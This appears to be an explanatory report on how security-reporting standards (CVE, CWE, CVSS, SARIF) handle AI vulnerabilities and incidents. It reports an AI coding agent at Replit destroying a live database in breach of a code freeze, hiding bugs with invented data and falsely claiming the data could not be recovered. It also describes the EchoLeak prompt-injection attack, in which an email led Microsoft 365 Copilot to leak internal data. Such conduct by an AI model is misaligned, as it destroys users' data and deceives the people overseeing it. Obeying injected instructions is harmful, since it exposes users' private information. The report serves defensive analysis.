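# What CVE, CWE, CVSS and SARIF teach about standard reporting of AI vulnerabilities and incidents

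## What the four standards do and what AI reports need

CVE, CWE, CVSS and SARIF are standards for reporting security problems in software. The oldest, CVE, began in 1999. Software makers, independent researchers, government agencies and security tool vendors use these standards to confirm that they are discussing the same problem and to judge how urgent it is. AI systems also fail in ways that should be reported, but there is no agreed way to report them yet. Through 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to build AI counterparts to the security standards. Much of that work focused on AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and permissions with little human direction.

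### Four functions

For a report to be useful to people who don't know its author, the problem needs a name, so that readers can be sure they mean the same one. It also needs a cause chosen from an agreed list, so that people can count how often the same mistake recurs, and a severity score, so that they can decide what to fix first. The report itself needs an exchange format, a file structure that different organisations' tools can read.

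CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) names vulnerabilities. MeriTalk reports that the American non-profit MITRE launched it in 1999 with federal sponsorship and under the oversight of CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which MITRE also runs, classifies the causes of vulnerabilities. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which belongs to FIRST, an international association of security response teams, scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10 based on its features. SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), a standard of the industry consortium OASIS, encodes one kind of report, the findings of tools that scan code for mistakes.

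Naming is probably the most important function. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), identifiers exist so that several parties can discuss a vulnerability and be confident that they mean the same one. More than 460 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign identifiers within an agreed scope. They had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by the middle of September, according to O'Flaherty's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). No company can read that many by hand, so software has to do the first part of triage (deciding which reports to handle first and who handles them). It can only do so if the fields are in predictable places.

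### The vocabulary

Security engineers and AI researchers share a set of words and use them differently, so the definitions need some care.

CWE lists weaknesses, which are types of mistakes in design or code, such as failing to check input, that can lead to vulnerabilities. CVE lists vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in particular products that an attacker could exploit. Thousands of CVE entries can therefore point to one CWE entry. The CVE glossary, quoted in VulDB's *Vulnerability*, similarly defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product.

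"Flaw" is the widest term, covering any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. For example, a chatbot that gives a parent dangerous medical advice has a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from earlier publications and uses it in a common reporting form for AI problems, which also accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents.

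An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm. A hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both definitions follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has done much of the work of defining these terms. Longpre and colleagues also count a policy violation as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. The term is broader still in computer security. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, uses a standard definition that includes occurrences that only potentially endanger a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Laws add their own terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act.

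Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they draw is that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals use the second. This fairly describes how people talk, but it leaves out the attacker, whom the security standards assume throughout.

### Safety reports and security reports

Security reporting covers attacks on a system, while safety reporting covers harm the system does to others, whether or not anyone intended it. *Safety and security are not the same*, a post by outside contributors on the OECD's site, gives examples of both. In two safety examples, nobody had tampered with the system. Amazon's Alexa recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old, and a traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, which led officials to fine an unrelated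 person. In a security example, someone allegedly fed fraudulent prompts to an AI trading agent through its dashboard, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

Readers need different information from the two kinds of report. After the Alexa case, a reader wants to know who was at risk, how badly, and whether it could happen to other children. After the trading agent case, a reader also wants to know how hard the trick is to repeat, how many people know it, and which other products share the component that failed. Those answers determine when to publish. If attackers already know about a vulnerability, there is little reason to withhold it from defenders. If hardly anyone knows, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the problem privately to those who can fix it before making it public.

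General AI incident forms leave this out. Bieringer and colleagues went through the 29 fields of the OECD's common format and found none about attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness. The reverse mistake happens as well. The contributors to the OECD site complain of security professionals who demand detailed attack documentation for human rights or robotics cases, where there was no attack to document. (They worked on *Mind the Gap* too, so the two texts amount to one argument and not two independent ones. The field count is easy to check, though, and the argument does not need much more than that.)

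A fault in a single product can be both a safety problem and a security problem. The OECD post describes a facial recognition system that fails to register people with certain features as human, which is a safety problem for those people. If burglars learn to alter their features so that a home security camera ignores them, the same fault becomes a security problem. Someone filing a report on the first day may not know which kind of problem it is. The contributors therefore want a clear route for passing a case from the safety process to the security process. That seems right, and it means the two processes need at least some fields in common.

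Two events from the summer of 2025 show the difference in practice.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Microsoft office programs. It needs to read its user's emails and files to be useful. In June 2025 the security startup Aim Security showed that an outsider could send the user one email with instructions that made Copilot gather internal data and expose it to the outsider. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a model finds instructions hidden in material it reads and follows them as if they came from its user.

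In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, attributes the flaw to agents processing trusted instructions and untrusted text together, with no reliable way to keep them apart. The attack got past protections that Microsoft had put at several points in its path. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, it left anything in Copilot's working context exposed, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched for the user.

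Aim called it the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything in the email. That is accurate, but the leak took place during an interaction with Copilot that the user had started, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about agents.

Aim found the problem in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and had fixed the vulnerability by the time both companies went public on 11 June. Aim held back its research until then, so coordinated disclosure worked more or less as intended. Gruss thought five months was very long for a fix of this kind, and attributed part of the delay to the problem's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain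 the problem to them.

Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. Aim repeats this, citing Microsoft, and CISA reviewed the case three days after publication and entered "none" under exploitation. Kumar and colleagues therefore code EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability, not as realised harm. In the OECD's terms, it was a hazard. This evidence shows only that there is no documented case of the attack being used, not that nobody ever used it.

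The existing process for reporting vulnerabilities handled EchoLeak without much trouble. Microsoft is a CNA and reserved an identifier on 9 April, two months before publication. The resulting public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has a name, a cause (CWE-74, a general class for injection problems) and a severity score (9.3 from Microsoft), all in JSON, a common text format for structured data. CISA then added three judgements to help with triage: no known exploitation, an attack that someone could automate, and total technical impact. Security people call this enrichment, which means adding severity, weakness class and affected products to a bare vulnerability record. SARIF played no part because it carries the findings of code scanners, and Aim's researchers found EchoLeak by reverse-engineering Copilot for about three months.

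CVE fits this case well but not perfectly. The field for the affected version holds only a dash, because Microsoft hosts Copilot and customers have no version number to look up. A bigger limitation is that the identifier covers only one product. Gruss's main worry was that agents from other companies have the same design fault, and a CVE entry for Copilot gives their makers no particular reason to check their own. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the problem being widespread. But *Mind the Gap* makes a similar point without relying on EchoLeak. It argues that attacks on AI generally work across models, while CVE records them product by product.

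### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a "vibe coding" service, in which a customer describes the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it and puts it online. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about nine days building an app this way. On 18 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin found that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. The agent then deleted the live database during a freeze in which Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

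The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles, according to a count SaaStr later published. SaaStr explains that Replit then used a single database for both development and the live product, so an agent that was supposed to be experimenting could destroy real data. When its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. It later wrote that it had panicked, and much of the press coverage repeated this, but a model's description of its own motives, produced on request after the event, is poor evidence of why it acted.

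The agent also told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway, and on 19 July reported that it had worked. SaaStr treats the false claim as a sign of the agent's tendency to make up technical limits, and separately lists its lack of access to Replit's backup documentation as a problem. Fortune (2025) left open whether the agent had made up the answer or lacked the correct information. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code. Lemkin still saw no way to enforce a freeze, and on 20 July the agent broke another one within seconds.

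The deletion did less harm than the headlines suggested. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports Lemkin's view that this was a demo app, though one with real data, and that he lost around 100 hours of work. That is still actual harm, so the deletion counts as an incident.

The details are less certain than those of EchoLeak. Masad confirmed the deletion, but nearly everything else comes from Lemkin's posts and from screenshots of the agent's messages. It is unclear what even the best-known detail, the eleven warnings in capital letters, referred to. SaaStr connects the warnings with the code freeze, while The Register quotes them just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. Such questions would be settled by the trajectory, the sequence of inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses through which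 an agent reached an outcome.

The security standards are of little use for this incident. Nobody exploited anything, so there is no vulnerability for CVE to name. CVSS scoring begins with how an attacker reaches the system, and there was no attacker. The shared database was arguably a weakness in the CWE sense, and an engineer at Replit might find it useful to file it that way. But the entry would omit what other users of agents most need to know, that the agent acted against explicit instructions and then gave a false account of the damage. The event is incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms, and AIR-2025-0061 in the registry of Kumar and colleagues, but it has no single name that Replit, its customers and the authorities all use. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its own actions on a 100-point scale.

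Neither case is unusual. Of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, 199 are responsible disclosures like EchoLeak, and only 2 of those had real consequences for anyone. Another 92 are safety failures with no adversary, like the Replit deletion, and 87 of those involved realised harm. These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because a failure without an attacker probably becomes public only when something has visibly gone wrong, while researchers disclose vulnerabilities to prevent harm. Still, the public record contains far more harm in a category that the security standards hardly cover than in the one that suits them best.

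### What counts as adoption

Three different things can make a standard "adopted", and a standard can manage one of them without the others.

The people who must produce reports have to use the standard, as Microsoft did with CVE for EchoLeak. They may not, because requesting a CVE identifier is voluntary and, as Bieringer and colleagues note, the work is unpaid. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers with AI flaws to report did not even know that reporting channels existed.

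The people who receive reports have to use the standard too, not only the people who write them. CISA and the US National Vulnerability Database built on Microsoft's record, and the Linux company Red Hat used the same identifier in its own notice to state that a product was not affected.

They also have to use it correctly, which is the easiest of the three to overlook. The National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak 7.5 and Microsoft scored it 9.3, so at least one field in a complete and widely used record is open to dispute. The Replit case is a plainer example. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, has every field filled in, including industry, stakeholders and types of harm. But its AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident cites "permanent data loss", although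 Lemkin had the data back by 19 July.

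## CVE: giving each vulnerability one shared name

Microsoft, CISA and Red Hat all used the name CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. Before 1999, no vulnerability had a shared name like this. Every security tool and database had its own list, and a company that used several had to work out which entries described the same vulnerability.

MITRE had this problem in its own network. Two of its staff, David Mann and Steven Christey, wanted to combine the results of scanners, which test computers for known vulnerabilities, with the alarms of intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks. Their 1999 paper, *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, gives the example of a 1991 vulnerability in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Anyone who could guess the internal reference to a file could open it without permission. One vendor called this "nfs-guess" and another called it "NFS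 file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it together with other vulnerabilities, under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only an expert who read all the descriptions could tell that they overlapped. It was also hard to count NFS problems, since one scanner had 13 tests for them, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4.

The work also grows quickly with the number of databases. Translating directly between n databases means maintaining n(n − 1)/2 mappings, so ten databases need 45. If each database maps to one shared list instead, ten mappings are enough. This loses some precision, because two entries that each roughly match the same shared-list entry may not match each other well. Mann and Christey thought this loss was acceptable, since hardly anyone was working on direct mappings.

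### A list that only identifies

"Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities" (1999) proposed that each entry on the shared list should have only a unique name and a short description, because every further field would be one more thing to disagree about. MITRE had already given up on recording the exact operating systems that each vulnerability affected, even for its own use, because the information was too hard to get. Anyone who wanted severity, causes or affected systems could keep those in their own database and link them to the shared name.

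Mann and Christey argued that a field doesn't need to agree on what vulnerabilities are and how to classify them before it starts listing them. They pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in the periodic table. The list was useful in the meantime.

The list also had to be free for anyone to use. Security companies held the copyright on some of the most complete databases of the time, so nobody else could pass them on. CVE's creators thought the list might also need a single neutral authority to settle conflicts.

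Mann and Christey presented the idea at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999, and things moved quickly from there. According to *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, MITRE formed an editorial board with 12 vendors and research organisations in May and launched the list in September with 321 entries. (Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) puts the board at 19 organisations. MITRE's own figure is probably the safer one.)

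### From discovery to published record

The CNAs now do much of the naming work, and many of them are software makers that name vulnerabilities in their own products. Organisations called Roots each supervise a group of CNAs, and a board approves the rules. MITRE is the secretariat and also a "CNA of last resort", which can assign an identifier when the usual CNA doesn't.

Under the CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026, a researcher who wants an identifier for a vulnerability in a company's product must first go to the CNA whose scope fits best, which is usually the company itself. The company has a right of first refusal. Under a condition the Program added in August, it loses that right if it only accepts requests under terms that restrict assigning and publishing.

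The CNA then decides whether the finding is a vulnerability. It should say no if the finding doesn't affect security. If it still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should say yes, so that people have a way to refer to the borderline case. It can't refuse just because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI.

If so, the CNA reserves an identifier, made up of a year and a number, and gives it to the researcher. The public record can come much later. For EchoLeak, the gap was two months.

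The next step after a refusal depends on whether the vulnerability is already public. If it is, and the CNA declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a Root must judge the case. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it has another 72 hours to get someone else to assign the identifier. If the vulnerability is still private and the CNA denies that it exists, the researcher has to start a dispute. If the CNA agrees that it exists but doesn't want to assign an identifier, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort.

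Once a CNA has made an identifier public, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. If it misses the 72-hour deadline, its Root can have a CNA of last resort publish the record and take ownership of it. A CNA must reject any identifier that it reserved but never used.

Anyone can dispute a published record, and a record under dispute carries a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The CNA can also reject a published record, for example because there turned out to be no vulnerability or because two CNAs had each assigned a number to the same one. It must explain why, which helps people who have already used the number.

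The obvious weak point is that a software maker is the first to judge its own product. Under the rules, other CNAs are to agree when a maker says that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for when it says that none does. The 72-hour limits help the researcher only once the vulnerability is public. Before that, a maker that wants to avoid a public record can at least delay it.

### One vulnerability or two

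A shared name is useful only if people agree on what counts as one vulnerability. Under CVE, two problems generally get separate names if developers could fix them independently.

Two photo apps might both let an attacker run code by sending a malformed image. If both apps contain the same image library and the mistake is in the library, there is one vulnerability, and both apps share its identifier. If each company wrote its own code and happened to make the same mistake, there are two vulnerabilities with separate identifiers. If the mistake is in the image format but a careful programmer could have handled the format safely, each unsafe app gets its own identifier. If there is no safe way to handle the format, the format gets a single identifier that covers every app.

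The same test applies within one app. Suppose a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it, which causes the app to write outside its memory. If the second problem occurs only because of the first, they are one vulnerability.

Under the rules, a CNA that doesn't know whether two problems can be fixed independently should assign one identifier. If it doesn't know whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should assign separate identifiers. The second situation is probably common, because CNAs often lack access to each other's code.

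Earlier CNAs used a different test. The CVE Program (2016) proposed counting by independent fixes instead of by type of vulnerability. Mistakes still happen under any rule. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, from an older version of the rules, attributes such mistakes to too little research into which products share code, poor communication between CNAs, and typing errors.

The yearly CVE total is roughly a count of separate repairs that someone has made public, so it doesn't measure danger. Ten trivial mistakes in an obscure program add ten times as much to the total as one mistake in a very widely used library.

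### What a record must contain

The minimum record has grown only a little since 1999. It must list at least one affected or possibly affected product, with details such as the maker, name and version. It must give the vulnerability's type or cause, preferably as a CWE entry, although since August 2026 a CNA that can't yet determine the cause may say so and add it later. It also needs a description in English and at least one public reference other than the record itself, so a vulnerability can never be made public through a CVE record alone.

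Some records also need tags. One tag marks vulnerabilities in products that no longer receive fixes, and another marks those in products that exist only as hosted services, where customers have no fix to install and often no other action to take.

This list leaves out a severity score and a machine-readable code for the product, both of which are optional. Software needs the code to match a record to the programs on a company's computers. CVE left the scores and product codes to others, as Mann and Christey had intended, and much of the trouble since 2024 comes from what happened to those others.

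### Why CVE spread

People usually credit CVE's success to some mixture of its small scope, neutrality, free use, delegation to CNAs, and demand from buyers. The early evidence is patchy, but it gives some indication of which factors mattered more.

At first, security vendors complained that CVE's scope was too small. In October 1999 Marcus Ranum, of the intrusion detection company NFR, wrote that CVE was a good start but too basic. *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes Ranum as unwilling to rewrite NFR's alerts "unless there's a huge demand for it", because NFR would have to add over 500 items to the list. Ranum expected other vendors to wait and see too. In the same thread, Aylward (1999) quotes an objection from Ted Doty of ISS, which owned one of the big commercial databases. Doty objected that CVE had no information on operating systems and no way to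 sort entries by risk or type, so it would not replace ISS's database soon.

Both companies later changed their minds. An article reposted by HITB, written when the list had 1,510 names, includes products from NFR and ISS among those that used CVE names. Around 2006, MITRE's compatibility programme covered more than 230 products and services, according to an email to the editorial board that Shostack quotes in *Happy Birthday, CVE!*. Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009) reported that the list held more than 38,000 entries by its tenth birthday.

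CVE's small scope and customer demand are the explanations that fit this sequence best. Doty's complaint was accurate, but the small scope also let ISS adopt CVE while keeping its own database, with the sorting and risk ratings that it sold. The company only had to add a column for the shared name. Demand was the condition that Ranum had set. Customers with several tools had good reason to want matching names, because they could then combine results and compare the tools' coverage. The US government was a large customer of this kind, and in 2002 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised federal agencies to give weight to CVE compatibility when buying security products. NFR's reasons aren't on record, so this doesn't prove that demand persuaded it.

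Neutrality and free use were probably necessary, but they weren't enough. The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), an independent catalogue that volunteers opened to the public in 2004, was also neutral between vendors and free to consult. It aimed for wider coverage than CVE and more analysis of each entry, and a small group had to do most of the work. Its maintainers shut it down in April 2016 and wrote that the industry did not want to contribute to it or support it.

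CVE had a head start and funding from the US government, which spent about $40 million on the contract in 2024, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). We can't tell from one closure which of these differences mattered most, but it suggests that a free catalogue needs a steady source of money, and that the money covers more entries when each takes less work. The fuller analysis survives mainly in paid products. Energy Central lists several other databases that build on CVE's names, including the commercial VulnDB and VulnCheck.

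Delegation to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) explains CVE's later size better than its early adoption. CVE took ten years to collect 38,000 entries, and now publishes that many in a few months. No single office could research and write them all. Delegation gives the work to organisations that know the product and already have to write an advisory about it, but there are hundreds of them, and their competence varies.

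### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

Most users need more than a bare CVE record. A company with thousands of computers needs to know which of them have the vulnerable version and how urgent the problem is. In the US, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new CVE record within about an hour, and analysts then add information to help answer these questions. Security tools worldwide download the results.

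The analysts mostly kept up until 2024. They are contractors, and that February their contract lapsed and enrichment nearly stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) is a harsh account of what followed.

NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog was about 13,000 vulnerabilities at the start of June, and NIST would have had to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline. The inspector general estimates that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have managed about 5,300, and NIST didn't have a fully trained team until November. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. A fairly simple calculation would have shown, on the day NIST announced the deadline, that it could not meet it.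 By the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000.

The delays reached the most urgent cases too. CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and federal agencies have two weeks to fix anything in it. The inspector general checked 226 vulnerabilities that entered the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 and found that NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34 percent of them. (One weekday was the inspector general's own standard. NIST had not set one.)

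CISA, another government agency, began its own enrichment in May 2024 and later supplied the triage judgements on EchoLeak. Its work could have helped NIST, but NIST's system couldn't show where data came from, and NIST didn't want CISA's work to look like its own. NIST finished the necessary changes in March 2025, ten months after CISA began. The inspector general estimates that duplicate work wasted about $200,000. The delay was a bigger problem than the wasted money.

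NIST seems only partly to blame for the backlog. It had two years' notice that it would need a new contractor, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, and it told the inspector general that it had no strategic plan for the database. But CISA did not renew its financial support in 2024, and practitioners who defended NIST in CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) point to budget cuts and a problem that had been building for years. Better planning would have avoided the sudden stop in 2024, but submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and the old method probably could not have coped with that on any likely budget.

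NIST eventually came to the same view. MeriTalk (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, a record output, and still could not keep pace. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three groups, which The Hacker News (2026) lists:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited ones, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
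- vulnerabilities in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, for example programs with special privileges on a computer or network

NIST still lists everything else, but marks it "Not Scheduled". It will not automatically add severity scores or product data to these records (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Users can ask for a review of a particular record. NIST also planned to move unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 to this category, according to VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*.

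This is a sensible way to ration limited capacity, and it also shrinks the backlog by relabelling much of it. Organisations whose software is neither critical nor used by the federal government now have to rely on what the CNA wrote, do the analysis themselves, or buy it.

### The contract scare of April 2025

The naming itself nearly stopped for a different reason. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but that no new CVEs would appear after 16 April. Former CISA director Jen Easterly compared CVE to libraries' Dewey Decimal System and warned that without it, defenders would waste time working out whether they were talking about the same problem, which was also the situation in 1999.

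The programme received an 11-month funding extension on 16 April. People close to it said that its funding had been settled at the last minute before, though apparently never so publicly. The same day, members of the CVE board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, so that the programme would no longer depend on a single government.

The extension would have run out in March 2026, but CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. On 21 January the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes cited by CSO Online (2026). *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports from unnamed sources that the programme seems to have moved from discretionary money to a protected line in CISA's budget. That would be a real improvement, but one agency of one government would still pay for a list that the whole world uses, and a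 future budget could remove that protection. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law.

### A hundred thousand records

The number of new CVE records rose sharply while the program's funding was settling down. In May 2026 the inspector general projected that the year's total would pass 60,000. It had passed 67,000 by 18 September, when a forecasting site expected 96,000 by the end of the year (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). By 18 November it was over 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). These figures imply about 260 new records a day up to mid-September and about 540 a day over the next two months.

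AI tools that find vulnerabilities are part of the reason for the jump. Many of the new records presumably describe mistakes that had been in the code for years, so the jump doesn't mean software suddenly got worse. But a person or program still has to check whether each record matters.

The quality of the records therefore matters more than it used to, and it isn't good. Tom Alrich leads a group that works on product identifiers for commercial software. In Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, he says the programme's most important problem is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable software identifier. NVD analysts used to add missing identifiers by hand, but they no longer do so by default for most records.

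Even a simple field like the publication time can be wrong. MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87 percent of its own recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It blames an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. These errors matter because the rules give CNAs 24 and 72 hours to publish, and nobody can check those deadlines from a record with the wrong time.

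### Who should run it

CISA argues that it should be responsible for the CVE program and should do the job better. Its "Quality Era" framework of September 2026 divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of the records. The framework suggests measures such as the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication. As Mascellino notes, it sets no targets or deadlines for these measures.

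The experts in Starks's article mostly liked the aims but doubted the plan. Alrich said that nothing in the plan would fix the missing identifiers. Caitlin Condon, of the security company VulnCheck, pointed out that CISA could measure many of the proposed indicators today but does not publish them. The complaint is fair, because without a baseline nobody will be able to tell whether the Quality Era has improved anything.

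CISA also argues against handing the programme to anyone else. It says a public agency is accountable for continuity and national security, while private organisations have conflicts of interest and owe their loyalty to shareholders. This argument is stronger against a company than against a non-profit like the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders, though a foundation that depended on vendors' donations could also have conflicts of interest. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, from the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, favours working with CISA.

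The CVE Foundation bases its case on the events of April 2025. Its founders said that some board members had long worried about the sustainability and neutrality of a global resource with a single government sponsor. *CISA vision for the CVE program*, a mailing-list post by a supporter of the Foundation, says that its leaders are all longtime board members and that it already has commitments for more than enough money to run the programme for a year. Those commitments are hard to test until the money is due. The Foundation's bigger difficulty is that CISA controls the contract and does not want to give it up.

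*CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes something in between. It recommends funding from governments, philanthropies and industry, and a governing body that includes other governments and the people who write and use the records. It would also separate the identifiers from other vulnerability work, which is close to the 1999 design. The events of 2024 give that separation some support, because CNAs went on naming vulnerabilities while enrichment at the NVD had nearly stopped.

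ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as required by an EU directive. The database gives each entry its own number and lists the CVE number if there is one. ENISA is also a CNA, so the database is closer to a European counterpart of the NVD than to a replacement for CVE. European users can turn to it if an American database has problems, but it still depends on the CVE Program for most of the shared names.

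GCVE is a decentralised scheme that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, started in April 2025. Each participating organisation gets its own number and can then issue identifiers without requesting them from a central body or following a central policy on what qualifies for one. Existing CVE identifiers use the number zero, so EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, is also GCVE-0-2025-32711. ETSI, a European standards body, has since reused the design for AI incidents.

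GCVE's main attraction is that losing a single contract can't bring it down. The risk is that two organisations give the same vulnerability different names and nobody connects them. CVE's first-refusal and counting rules exist largely to prevent this, and they need someone with the authority to settle overlaps. If many organisations issue their own identifiers, somebody will have to maintain the mappings between them, which Mann and Christey wanted to avoid. Keeping CVE numbers valid limits this problem for now, as long as most issuers continue to use them.

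### What to do about the data

None of these governance proposals specifies who will enrich 100,000 records a year. In *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), ITIF, also a think tank, suggests formally dividing the work between CISA and NIST. CISA would lead on vulnerabilities that attackers are using, while NIST would supply the product data for them and maintain the wider database. Software would check submissions for gaps and duplicates, and people would handle the difficult cases. Vendors could submit product names through an online portal instead of by email, as they do now.

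In August 2026, NIST issued a request for information on the whole process from discovery to repair, with responses due by 13 October. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), the questions include whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. NIST has already started work on an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment and on a revision of its scheme for naming products, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*.

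Most of those who answered or commented wanted more than a faster database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, offers NIST four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, argues that the solution should include vulnerability disclosure. This argument has some merit. AI enrichment can fill in a missing score or product code after publication, but the product's maker usually knows which versions are affected before anyone else and could put that in the record on the first day.

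## Names and counting rules for AI flaws and incidents

An AI flaw can get a CVE identifier if it lets someone violate a security policy. That covers EchoLeak but leaves out a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and an agent that deletes a database without being told to. Several projects have tried to name what CVE leaves out, and all have had trouble deciding what counts as one flaw or one incident.

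### Which AI flaws can get a CVE identifier

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses in a product and, more broadly, any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The broader part matters more for AI, because a model's behaviour can break a policy even when its code has no errors.

Flaws in the software around a model fit CVE fairly easily. For example, an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems. The record for this flaw, CVE-2024-3303, appears in GCVE's *CWE 1427*. It lists the affected versions, such as 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2, so customers can check whether theirs is affected and install the fix.

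It is less clear how well CVE captures AI flaws in general. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) studies this by building a system of AI agents that sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, about the AI supply chain, and about adversarial attacks on AI.

It is harder to decide whether a model's own behaviour should get a CVE identifier. According to the CVE Program's (2024) notes from an October workshop, its AI working group said that a poor answer from a language model does not get an identifier, but that a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy might. The group noted that this test is difficult to apply because AI companies are generally not specific about what their models will not generate. It also discussed whether a model that writes insecure code deserves an identifier, and noted that the answer may require statistics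 because the same model also writes secure code.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, probably don't qualify as vulnerabilities in most cases. Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention jailbreaks, but a model's trained refusals seem to fit the description of an imperfect mitigation well.

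Under CVE's rules, CNAs should also treat default settings that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, so an agent that ships with permission to run any command without asking could qualify if an attacker can exploit that permission. CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so a serious flaw in an unreleased model that an AI company runs internally would not get a CVE identifier.

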